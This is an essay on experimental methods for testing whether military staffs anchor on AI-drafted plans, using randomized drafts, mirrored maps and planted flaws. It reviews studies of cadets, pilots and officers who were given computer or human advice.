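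A fact sheet can also reveal the plan. If it contains six facts about the northern ford and one about the southern, readers will guess which crossing its author preferred. Researchers can check for this by showing the sheet to a few officers outside the experiment and asking them to guess the plan. If most of them guess correctly, the researchers should add facts about the alternatives and give those facts to the staffs with the draft too.

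### Comparing AI help with human help

A commander may also want to know whether AI drafts pose a special problem or whether staffs would stay just as close to a draft from another headquarters. Testing this requires a comparison group that gets human help. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used such a group in 2005 to test RAID, a program that predicted enemy moves in urban fighting and recommended responses. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes simulated battles of about two hours against a live enemy team. The commander got advice from the software in some battles and from four experienced staff members, who made the same kinds of prediction, in others.

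The same commander fought both battles in each pair, several days apart, with advice from the software in one and from a human staff in the other. The order varied. The experimenters did not tell the enemy team which it was facing, and its members said afterwards that they couldn't work it out. The commander did better with the software in 11 of 18 pairs. If the two kinds of advice were equally good, the commander would do better with the software in at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the software was better. But the stated goal was only for the software to match the human staff, and its average score was higher.

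A drafting experiment could copy much of this design, but it would be safer to use separate staffs for the human and AI conditions than to use the same commander twice, because a staff would remember its first plan. Alternating which condition comes first would spread this effect equally across both conditions but would not remove it.

Human and AI drafts will also differ in content, so comparing how closely staffs follow each one can mislead without a baseline from staffs that had no draft. Suppose plans by staffs given the human draft score 0.75 for resemblance to it, and plans by staffs given the AI draft score 0.70 for resemblance to that one. If plans by staffs with no draft score 0.60 against the human draft and 0.50 against the AI draft, the human draft increased resemblance by 0.15 and the AI draft by 0.20. The AI draft therefore had the larger effect, despite its lower raw score.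 The same no-draft group can supply both baselines.

### Changing only the author's name

The label test described earlier is a simpler way to isolate the influence of the source, because the text stays the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such a test with 236 West Point cadets, although their task was much simpler than planning. Each cadet judged ten aircraft, looking at a picture of each for seven or ten seconds and using the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

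The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation: whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. Participants in a ninth condition received no advice. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

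Participants changed their answers about as often after advice from an algorithm as after advice from a human analyst. The rates were 6.5% and 6.1% for cadets, and 12.1% and 11.1% for the public, and both differences could be due to chance. The summary statistics in the same paper give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons are safer to use than the rates themselves. Cadets responded more to what they were told about the source's testing, changing 8.5% of their answers for a source described as well tested and 4.6% for one described as still in testing.

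That last result matters for labelling draft plans. If one label reads "produced by the Army's validated planning model" and the other reads "produced by officers in another brigade", the staff also learn from the first that somebody has checked the source. A difference in survival might then be due to the word "validated" rather than AI. Both labels should include the same claim about reliability, or the experimenter should vary that claim separately, as Kahn and colleagues did.

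The study also found that cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, and rejected right advice in 44.4%, compared with 45.1%. These percentages are less simple than they look. The cadet figures rest on 516 trials from the easier rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect

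236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice of any kind. The 516 trials therefore seem to include both right and wrong advice, and both advice that agreed with the cadet's first answer and advice that contradicted it.

If so, cadets followed roughly 8% of wrong recommendations and the public followed roughly 18%, about twice the headline figures. The researchers' statistical model, which uses only the trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3% and 18.2%. The 44% figure for rejecting right advice has a more serious problem, because it apparently includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If it does, it greatly overstates how often cadets distrusted good advice.

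The difference between cadets and the public is also harder to interpret than the effect of the label, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the public had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups also differed in country, military training and the year of the survey.

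Identifying aircraft is very different from writing a plan as a staff. Each aircraft had a correct identity, each person worked alone, and a decision took seconds. Most importantly, the cadets had already given their own answer when the advice arrived. A staff that starts with a finished draft has no first answer to defend. The weak effect of the AI label may therefore not carry over to planning, though the design would. Using it with staffs takes much longer, because a cadet made ten decisions in about 12 minutes, while a staff may need a whole day to write one plan.

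The label also has to be believable. Officers who use language models every week may recognise a model's style, so the experimenter should ask them at the end who they think wrote the draft. To avoid lying to them, the experimenter could have a model write the draft and an officer check and approve every line. The experimenter could then truthfully tell some staffs that a model wrote it and others that an officer approved it. This would be a weaker test of authorship, because approval adds authority of its own.

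### Letting the staff think first

The experimenter can also vary when staffs receive the draft. Some receive it with the orders. The others first spend an hour sketching their own plan, hand in a copy, and then see the draft. If both groups have the same total planning time, a difference between their final plans shows the effect of seeing the draft first.

The sketches also show which staffs the draft could have moved. Suppose 20 staffs sketch a plan, and 11 choose the northern ford while nine choose the southern. All 20 then see the northern draft, and six of the nine switch. Six out of nine, or 67%, is a more informative figure than six out of 20, or 30%, because the other 11 staffs had already chosen the northern ford. Including those 11 would repeat the apparent problem with the West Point percentages.

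Some of those six might have switched without seeing the draft, so the experimenter also needs a group of staffs that sketch a plan, hand it in and finish planning without a draft. If two of every nine staffs in that group that sketch a southern plan finish with a northern one, the draft accounts for about four of the six switches. The West Point experiment doesn't allow this comparison, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

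Sketching first may also reduce anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before putting it to an AI system. Yet they judged that the War College team anchored on the system's plan even though it had started without the system. They don't say whether the team had written anything down before using it. An hour of discussion may leave a staff with no clear position, so it is better to require a written sketch that names the crossing, the main effort and the task of the reserve.

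A staff may also become attached to its own sketch and ignore a better draft, so a final plan that differs from the draft does not prove careful thought. Blind grades can help by showing whether the staffs that sketched first produced worse plans.

### More time, or a reason to be different

To test whether a longer deadline weakens the draft's pull, researchers need four groups: staffs with the draft and staffs without it, at deadlines of 10 and 20 hours. The staffs without the draft must be tested at both deadlines because extra time may change what people plan on their own. If the pull is 0.20 at 10 hours and 0.08 at 20, the longer deadline reduced it by 0.12.

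A commander would learn from this that allowing more time helps, but not how. The officers might have used the extra time to check the draft, develop a southern crossing, or redo a supply plan they already knew was wrong. An observer can narrow this down by recording how each staff spends its time.

A reward for originality tests whether staffs could depart from the draft if they had a reason to. Researchers have tried such rewards with people writing alongside AI, but none of the military trials above used one. In planning, the reward could backfire, because a staff might move its main force to the southern ford simply to look original, which wouldn't help the commander. It would be better to reward a second course of action that differs from the draft and that independent officers judge workable. If staffs offered this reward regularly produce one and staffs without it don't, the staffs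 without it probably could have found an alternative but saw no reason to look.

### Keeping the groups comparable

A carefully chosen comparison group is of little use if the groups differ in other ways. In the mission analysis trial at the Command and General Staff College, the human staff spent about 70 person-hours and the AI team about four. Any difference between their briefings could come from the number of people, the time they had or the AI. An anchoring experiment should use staffs of the same size with the same mix of specialties, and assign them to groups at random. If there are only a few staffs, the experimenter can first match them in pairs by experience, then toss a coin to decide which staff in each pair gets the AI draft.

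Equal planning time is harder to define, because a draft replaces some of the staff's work. If all staffs have ten hours, those with the draft may have several hours left to check it or consider alternatives. That is a real benefit of having a draft, and a common deadline includes it in the result, as a real operation would. If each staff can instead stop when it is satisfied, as the Fort Leavenworth officers could, the experimenter can measure planning time. But the staffs with the draft might then finish early, and the experimenter could not tell whether they would have reconsidered the draft in the remaining hours.

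Training can create differences too. Chapa and Cantu found that the Marine students often struggled to get useful answers because they had little practice with their tool. A weak effect in such a trial may only mean that people couldn't use the software. Warning the draft group about typical AI errors can also distort the comparison, because those officers will then check everything more carefully, including their own work. All staffs should therefore receive the same training, even those that will never see a draft.

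Handing out a printed draft avoids most of the software problem. If the draft is written before the experiment begins, the staff's own ideas also can't shape it, as they can when a staff prompts the model itself, as the War College team did. Officers who already favour the northern ford may ask for "a plan to cross in the north", and the draft will then match their final plan because it reflects what they already thought. A printed draft also gives every staff in the group the same text. However, it is less realistic, because officers who use these tools in practice can question the model and ask for another version.

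The staffs also need equal access to information, and giving them the same documents isn't enough. In DASH 3 the people and the software started with the same 20 or so pages, but the people didn't remember everything in them. A draft can summarize a long order, so staffs that have one may plan better simply because they overlook less. A fact sheet can also summarize the order, without proposing a plan.

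Finally, officers on a staff talk to each other as part of the job, and the Marine students often asked a colleague when they could have asked the model. One officer's access to a draft can therefore influence the whole staff, so the experimenter should assign whole staffs to a condition and count each staff as one observation.

Talk between staffs is more damaging because it hides the effect. Suppose, as before, that 85% of staffs with the draft cross in the north and 55% of staffs without it would do so. Over lunch, a third of the no-draft staffs hear about the northern plan and then behave as if they had read it. The share crossing in the north in their group rises to

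(2/3 × 55%) + (1/3 × 85%) = 65%,

and the measured effect of the draft falls from 30 points to 20. In the RAID trials a separate control team monitored all communications, and Ownby and Kott report that the experimenters discarded a few pairs of battles that had been contaminated. At a staff college it is easiest to run all the staffs on the same day in separate rooms, with instructors who have not read the draft and cannot drop hints about it. A short questionnaire at the end can ask what each officer had heard about the other groups' plans.

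## Giving staffs drafts that differ in arbitrary features

The two-ford comparison introduced earlier is the best way to measure anchoring without an answer key. The experimenter randomly gives each staff a draft that crosses at either the northern or the southern ford. The experimenter doesn't need to know which plan is best, only that neither crossing is better than the other.

A staff given the northern draft may have examined the northern ford and rightly judged it good, but it can't have found a sound reason to prefer that ford to the southern one, because none exists. Informed adoption can therefore explain why a staff kept a good crossing, but not why the two groups of staffs chose different crossings.

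Psychologists use uninformative anchors for the same reason. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of anchoring research, Chapman and Johnson (2000) argue that the influence of such an anchor is clearly a bias because it is hard to defend as a rational use of information. In one experiment they cite, people estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a number derived from their phone number. In a draft plan, details that the author could equally well have decided differently can serve as uninformative anchors.

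### Finding features that could go either way

The experimenter can start by listing the draft's choices and marking those that a coin flip could have settled. In the river crossing, these might include which ford the main force uses, whether the feint comes before or after the artillery fires on the far bank, and when the commander commits the reserve.

The staff also has to notice the feature. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer rates, while one page did not. An arbitrary feature should therefore appear in the draft's sketch and statement, not just in one cell of the matrix. The experimenter should measure the quantity that the drafts vary. When people valued consumer goods, anchors in dollars affected their answers in dollars but not in years of life expectancy. By analogy, a draft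 with an early reserve hour may change the reserve hour in the final plan without making the plan bolder in general.

To check that the two versions are equally good, the experimenter can show both to officers who will not take part and ask which they would choose. An even split in a small group is weak evidence that they are. If ten officers choose the north and ten the south, the true share of officers who prefer the north could be from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing that range to 40% to 60% would take about 96 officers.

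An even split can also hide disagreement, with half the officers convinced that the north is better and half that the south is. To check for this, the experimenter can improve one version slightly, for example by shortening the southern approach by ten minutes, and ask again. Nearly all the indifferent officers should now choose the south, while those with firm views will mostly keep their original choice.

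Hidden differences in merit are more troublesome than obvious ones. Suppose the northern ford is better for a reason that takes hours of study to find. If only the staffs given the northern draft study that ford and find the reason, part of the gap between the groups comes from what they learned rather than from anchoring. Both groups would notice an obvious advantage and shift toward the northern ford, which would narrow the gap. The officers who compare the versions therefore need enough time to find what a staff might find in a day.

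The wording of the drafts can also give the staffs different information, for example if the northern draft mentions firm riverbanks and the southern draft doesn't mention the banks. Both drafts should include the same facts about both fords and differ only in which ford the brigade uses.

### Mirroring the map

The experimenter can rely less on officers' opinions by making the two crossings mirror images. Suppose the river runs from north to south and the brigade attacks from the west. The map-maker draws an east–west line midway between the fords and makes everything south of it a reflection of everything north of it, including slopes, roads, woods and enemy positions. The brigade's starting point, its objective and the enemy reserve are all on the line. The southern draft is then a reflection of the northern draft, and each crossing has the same advantages and disadvantages.

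Some features of the map can't be made symmetrical. The river flows one way, so one ford is upstream, and wrecked bridging equipment could drift from it towards the other. There may also be a friendly brigade on only one flank. To balance these differences, half the staffs can receive a map on which the river flows the other way and the friendly brigade is on the other flank. If each draft is used equally often with each map, a preference for the upstream ford raises the number of northern crossings on one map and lowers it on the other, so it cancels out in the average. A perfectly symmetrical map also looks artificial, and officers who notice may guess the purpose of the experiment. Changing harmless details, such as village names, can disguise the symmetry.

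Flipping an ordinary map would not be enough, because it would cancel a habit of preferring the north but leave the better road at the same ford. Mirrored maps and the ten-minute test of indifference are proposals made here, not established methods for planning experiments.

### Varying several features and coding them

A single yes-or-no feature yields very little information for a day of a staff's time. With three features that each have two versions, the experimenter can write eight drafts, one for each combination. If 24 staffs take part, only three receive each draft, but the comparison for each feature still uses all 24. For example, 12 staffs with northern drafts are compared with 12 that have southern ones.

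*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) used this arrangement with people writing short stories on a phone. In one story, an AI system's word suggestions steered a doctor character towards being a man or a woman and, independently, towards being confident or unconfident. The experimenters assigned about 100 people to each of the four combinations.

All eight drafts have to make military sense, which rules out some features. Other features depend on each other. If the main force crosses in the north, the guns, the supply route and the reserve's hill probably have to be there too. A staff that keeps the crossing will then keep all of them, so counting them separately would count one decision four times. Treating them as one feature is safer. Even when features could vary separately, a staff that is happy with the draft may keep them all. Three features from each of 24 staffs therefore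 give 72 answers but only 24 independent observations.

The experimenter should write the coding rules before anyone reads the plans. The rules should specify whether a plan that sends 60% of the force north counts as a northern crossing, and how to code a plan in which the brigade crosses at a third place or the reserve is committed "on order" without an hour. Someone who decides these cases after seeing the results can easily, even unintentionally, choose the answers that produce an effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk with a test of whether language models themselves show anchoring. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers produced 2,430 versions of the test, which could lead to divergent conclusions.

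Two people who don't know which draft each staff received can then apply the rules and compare their answers. They should code the decision and ignore the wording, because a staff may reword a draft but keep its ideas. One writer quoted in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) said of text adapted from AI suggestions, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Language models can help with the coding. Baumler and Daumé had one identify the gender and traits of characters in short stories, and its kappa with human coders was 0.77, but plans will probably be harder to code.

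### Calculating the pull

For a yes-or-no feature, the pull is the share of staffs that keep the feature when their draft has it, minus the share that choose it when their draft has the alternative. In an invented example, 12 staffs receive a northern draft and nine of them attack in the north. Another 12 receive a southern draft and four of them attack in the north. The pull is

9/12 − 4/12 = 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42.

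A pull of 0 means the choice of draft made no difference, and 1 means every staff followed its draft. With 24 staffs, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time even if the drafts had no influence. An experimenter would need roughly 19 staffs with each draft for an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 0.42.

We can also express this result as the share of staffs that match their own draft. Nine staffs with northern drafts and eight with southern drafts do, or 17 of 24 (71%). If drafts had no influence, the expected share would be 50%, even if most officers preferred the north, because half the drafts go each way. The experimenter can combine several yes-or-no features by scoring each staff on the share of its draft's arbitrary features that it kept. The average score should be 50% if the drafts don't matter.

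For a number, such as the hour at which the reserve goes in, the experimenter can use the same anchoring index as for the wheel of fortune:

index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose half the staffs receive a draft that commits the reserve at H+6, or six hours after the attack begins, and half receive one that commits it at H+12. If the median final plans commit it at H+7.5 and H+10.5, the index is

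(10.5 − 7.5) / (12 − 6) = 0.5.

The drafts were six hours apart and the final plans were three hours apart, so half the difference between the drafts survived.

The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). According to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on attempts to repeat such experiments, they gave 156 psychology students at Berkeley 15 quantities to estimate. A calibration group gave estimates without an anchor. The others first said whether each quantity was more or less than an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's estimates, so each was low or high but still a number some people would have given unprompted.

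For one question, about the length of the Mississippi, *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles and median answers of 300 and 1,500 miles. The index is therefore 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62.

Two other experiments show how much the size of anchoring effects can vary. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on demonstrating the effect in class, reports that judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison passed sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12. The judges are a useful comparison for staffs because they were experts working on a question with no answer key. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 British and American adults, people estimated the number of births per day in the United States after seeing an anchor of 100 or 50,000. The gap between the median estimates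 was 24,000 among people working alone and 2,000 among people who had to consult a chatbot first.

| Question | Anchors | Gap between answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi (miles) | 70 and 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.62 |
| U.S. births per day, without a chatbot | 100 and 50,000 | 24,000 | 0.48 |
| African countries in the UN (%) | 10 and 65 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Prison sentence (months) | 12 and 34 | almost 8 | about 0.35 |
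| U.S. births per day, with a chatbot | 100 and 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.04 |

The last row is a poor guide to planning because the anchor didn't come from the chatbot and the question has an answer (about 9,900) that a chatbot could help people find. Also, only 70% of the people who had to consult the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those working alone, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

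The percentile rule is also a good way to choose the hours in the drafts. The experimenter can have some pilot staffs plan without a draft and use the 15th and 85th percentiles of the hours they choose. An hour far outside that range may be wrong rather than arbitrary. Percentiles also help combine different quantities. A reserve hour and a distance in kilometres have no common scale, but the experimenter can convert each staff's answer into its percentile among staffs that had no draft, then average the percentiles.

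### What a no-draft group adds

The pull of 0.42 is the difference between the two groups of staffs, but it doesn't show whether both drafts contributed to it. Suppose another 12 staffs plan without a draft and six of them attack in the north. The northern draft would then have raised the share attacking there from 50% to 75%, and the southern draft would have lowered it to 33%, so both would have had some effect. If eight of the 12 attacked in the north instead, the northern draft would have added only 8 points and the southern draft would have removed 33.

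The same check works for the reserve hour. If staffs without a draft commit the reserve at a median of H+8, the early draft moved the median by half an hour out of a possible two hours, an index of 0.25. The late draft moved it by two and a half hours out of a possible four, an index of 0.63. The overall index of 0.5 would not show that staffs accepted delay more readily than haste. On the Mississippi question, the calibration group's median was 800 miles, which gives indices of 0.68 for the low anchor and 0.58 for the high one, so both had a similar effect.

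Experiments on writing with AI have produced both patterns. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. They were randomly assigned to write alone, with an assistant that argued for social media, or with one that argued against it. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29 in its own direction. The effect was 0.38 for people who took less than 160 seconds and a smaller but still clear 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

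Baumler and Daumé found that suggestions of a woman changed what people wrote more than suggestions of a man did. In one of their stories, the writers introduced a detective's partner. Among partners whose gender was clear, the published ratios imply that 13% were women when people wrote without suggestions. Suggestions of a woman raised this to 42%, while suggestions of a man lowered it only to 9%, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between the two kinds of suggestion is 33 points, and 29 of them come from the suggestions of a woman. Most people would have written about a man anyway, so the share had little room to fall, and the small drop doesn't show that people ignored the suggestions of a man.

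This happens when people aren't indifferent to a feature. An experimenter who had tested only suggestions of a man might have concluded that suggestions have no influence. In a planning experiment, if 11 of 12 staffs in the no-draft group attacked in the north, that would suggest the fords aren't equal, even if the officers who compared them thought they were.

### How close published experiments have come

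None of the military trials described earlier gave staffs drafts that differed in arbitrary features. The closest military experiment concerns a moral choice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 U.S. military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

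These cadets seem easy to sway, but every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Some may have changed their answers just because the experimenters kept asking the same question, and no group answered it repeatedly without advice. The options also differed in merit, since total deaths ranged from four to six million. A paired version would have chosen each cadet's first recommendation at random.

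In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and an AI agent disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed their identifications when the agent disagreed. However, each target had a true identity, so the task was closer to the West Point aircraft task than to planning.

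Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, randomly assigned advice on a question that has no answer key. ChatGPT had given answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, and the experimenters showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a judgement. Participants' judgements followed the advice they received. When the choice was whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley, the advice changed which answer the majority gave.

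The study has two weaknesses. Every participant received advice, so the results can't show whether both kinds of advice influenced people equally. The analysis also kept only the 41% of participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people may remember advice better if it influenced them. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 people, found that advice didn't influence every decision. For example, advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect.

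Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the judgements participants said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read. The advice was assigned at random, so their true unaided judgements should have been about the same in both groups. An experimenter therefore can't replace paired drafts with a questionnaire that asks officers how much the draft influenced them.

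### Could the staff be taking the draft's choice as a hint?

A staff may assume the model had a reason for choosing the northern ford, even if the draft doesn't give one. Chapman and Johnson raise the same worry about ordinary anchoring experiments, where people may assume that the experimenter wouldn't mention a useless number. Following such a hint isn't foolish, but it doesn't count as informed adoption because nobody has examined the reason.

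To test for this, the experimenter can truthfully tell half the staffs that the model produced two versions and a coin flip determined which one they received. If the draft's choice influences these staffs much less than the others, the others were probably treating it as a hint.

The effect of telling staffs that a feature of their draft was chosen at random is hard to predict. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes two experiments in which people watched dice produce the anchor, and the anchor had no effect on the prices at which they would sell goods. But BIT told its participants that the number was random, and those working alone still anchored strongly. The results may differ because people have some idea of what a bottle of wine is worth to them, but very little idea of how many babies are born in a day. A staff choosing between equally good fords also has little else to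 go on, so I would expect the draft to influence its choice somewhat even after the announcement.

### Does it matter if a harmless choice survives?

A staff loses nothing by keeping the northern ford if the southern one is no better. A pull of 0.42 therefore shows that the drafts influenced where brigades cross, but not that they made any single plan worse. The harm comes when many staffs use the same draft, because an enemy can then predict their plans more easily.

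A draft that influences arbitrary features of a staff's plan may not influence more important choices. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on doctors' estimates of risk but did not change the treatments they chose. A staff might likewise copy the draft's reserve hour and still reject a dangerous crossing. To find out, researchers need to give staffs drafts with features that are wrong from the start or that later information makes wrong.

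A smaller step is to make the draft's arbitrary choice worse by a known amount. On a mirrored map, the experimenter can make the approach to the draft's ford 20 minutes longer for some staffs and an hour longer for others, and leave everything else equal. Suppose 10% of staffs without a draft choose the ford with the 20-minute delay, compared with 50% of staffs whose draft uses it. The draft is then delaying many brigades by 20 minutes. If almost no staff keeps the draft's ford when the delay is an hour, the influence is real but limited, and the commander knows roughly how long a delay it can cause.

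## Planting flaws in the draft and tracing which survive

Experimenters can plant a few provable errors in an otherwise sound draft, such as sending 70-ton tanks over a bridge with a 40-ton limit. Anyone with the orders and a vehicle handbook can confirm this error, whereas nobody can prove that the northern crossing is the best plan for the brigade. If a staff's final order still sends the tanks over the bridge, the draft's merits can't explain it. Either the staff didn't examine that part properly, or they saw the error and left it in. Correcting the route takes five minutes and leaving it would strand the tanks, so the staff is less likely to have kept it to save work than in the two-ford comparison.

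None of the military trials described so far planted flaws in a draft. Two other experiments, one with airline pilots and one with officers predicting enemy plans, did something similar by including a case in which the software gave a poor answer. Researchers in engineering design have planted faults in pictures of products such as coffee cups.

### Airline pilots and a poor route

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a planning program on 30 airline pilots, who had 9,300 hours of flying experience on average. In each of four cases, an aircraft was already in the air and the pilot had to decide what to do about thunderstorms ahead. Chance decided which version each pilot used, with ten pilots per version:

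- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on points on a weather map, and the computer worked out altitudes, timings and fuel use.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, they had both tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

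The experimenters chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Smith and colleagues considered a western route more reasonable.

| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Explored more than one class of route |
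|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On-request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In their abstract, Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That claim rests on four pilots against one. Five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups took the eastern route. If the version made no difference, any five of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones who took it, which gives 15,504 possible sets of five. In 2,100 of these, exactly four of the five are in the automatic group, and in 252 all five are. Doubling the total, to include equally uneven results in the other direction, gives

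2 × (2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.30.

Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The difference of 30 percentage points is compatible with anything from an 8-point fall to a 60-point rise, and reliably detecting a true difference of 30 points would have required about 32 pilots per group. The abstract of the journal article on the experiment, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, does not repeat the fourfold figure.

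The result for the on-request version is harder to interpret, because the route the computer suggested depended on what the pilot asked for. Pilots who asked for no turbulence and no rain got the eastern route, while those who allowed a little of each got a western one. Some pilots using this version may therefore never have seen the flawed suggestion.

The evidence of influence is much stronger in the first case, where the influence did no harm. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version took the computer's route, compared with only two of the ten with the sketching version. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Most of the sketching pilots stayed farther from the storm, apparently because drawing each leg made them look closely at it, but Smith and colleagues considered both routes reasonable.

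In the second case, the suggestion was good. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a slower route that used about 3% more fuel, and none of the pilots with the automatic version did. Counting only planted flaws would miss this benefit, so evaluators should also count the mistakes that a draft prevents. The fourth case showed no clear difference between the versions.

All the pilots did the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version had seen two sound suggestions before the poor one. This may have made them more trusting. Staffs that have received good drafts for weeks would be in a similar position, which an experimenter could imitate by first giving each staff a sound draft for a practice mission.

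Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored another kind of route in the third case, so they weren't accepting the suggestion blindly. Several worked out a western route, rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence in its last third, and went back to the computer's eastern route. They showed no sign of considering whether the storms beside that route might move or grow. Smith and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. A staff could likewise develop a southern crossing, reject it over one drawback, and never check the northern one for worse drawbacks.

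In a follow-up, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) extended the work to dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. They report on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, apparently the same pilots as before. They conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation affects how that person assesses the situation and compares solutions, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. Including dispatchers makes the general conclusion more credible but doesn't strengthen the comparison of four pilots with one.

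### Officers and a missing enemy plan

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether flawed suggestions have a similar effect in military planning. Weasel is a program that lists the courses of action open to an enemy, given assumptions about the enemy's position, units and habits. Nine Army and nine Air Force participants, with one to 21 years of military experience, each worked on three scenarios. One was hard, one was easy, and in the third, Weasel's list left out every course of action in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

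Each participant used three ways of working, one per scenario:

- write a list by hand, then see Weasel's list and choose between the two
- write a list by hand, then see Weasel's list and revise their own if they wished
- see Weasel's list first, then write their own.

The experimenters balanced the order of scenarios and methods across participants, and two officers graded the lists. Using Weasel raised the average grade, mainly among the less experienced participants. The average grade didn't fall even in the scenario where Weasel's list was incomplete. But some participants repeated Weasel's omission, which an evaluator who looked only at the average grade would have missed.

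Hayes and colleagues are inconsistent about how many people repeated it. They first say three out of 18, but then say that three of "the five" who did so were experts, and later that four of the five had written their own list first. No later version seems to resolve this. Five is more likely because both breakdowns depend on it, and the original three may be the number of experts.

If five is the correct count, 28% of participants left out the enemy plans missing from Weasel's list after seeing it. Only one participant left them out when working by hand, but those who saw Weasel's list first never wrote an unaided list for that scenario. If the design was fully balanced, only 12 people did, so the unaided rate was about 1 in 12, or 8%. On these figures, Weasel's list raised the rate of this error by about 19 percentage points, or by about 8 points if only three people repeated the omission.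 Either increase could easily be due to chance.

Experience did not seem to protect participants from repeating the omission. Hayes and colleagues counted anyone with at least six years of military service as an expert. Three of the five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 less experienced participants. A gap this large would appear about 10% of the time by chance, so it doesn't show that experts are more vulnerable, but it also gives no reason to expect senior officers to catch such flaws.

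Writing their own list first didn't seem to protect people either. Hayes and colleagues had expected it might, because the flight-planning research suggested that people copy fewer flaws if they explore a problem before seeing the computer's answer. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had worked on their own first, though about three would be expected by chance because two of the three methods began that way. The rates were roughly 4 in 12 for people who worked first and 1 in 6 for people who saw Weasel's list first. The experiment had too few people to show whether working first helps, harms or does nothing.

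At least three of the four who worked first had included the missing enemy plans in their own list and then gave them up, since only one participant in the whole experiment had made the omission by hand. Some may have done so because they had to choose between two complete lists and thought Weasel's was better overall. An experimenter who has staffs sketch a plan before they see a draft should therefore check whether they later drop sound parts of the sketch.

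### Faults copied from a picture

The practice of planting faults and counting how many are copied comes from engineering design. In experiments that David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991, student designers worked alone on products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of them received a picture of an existing solution. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, explain that the pictures deliberately included problematic features, such as ones that contradicted the instructions. Students who saw the pictures tended to repeat these features, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular ones.

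Some of these faults are as easy to prove as the overloaded bridge. *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup* describes a task in which the cup had to work without straws or mouthpieces, so a design with a straw is wrong even if the rest of it is clever.

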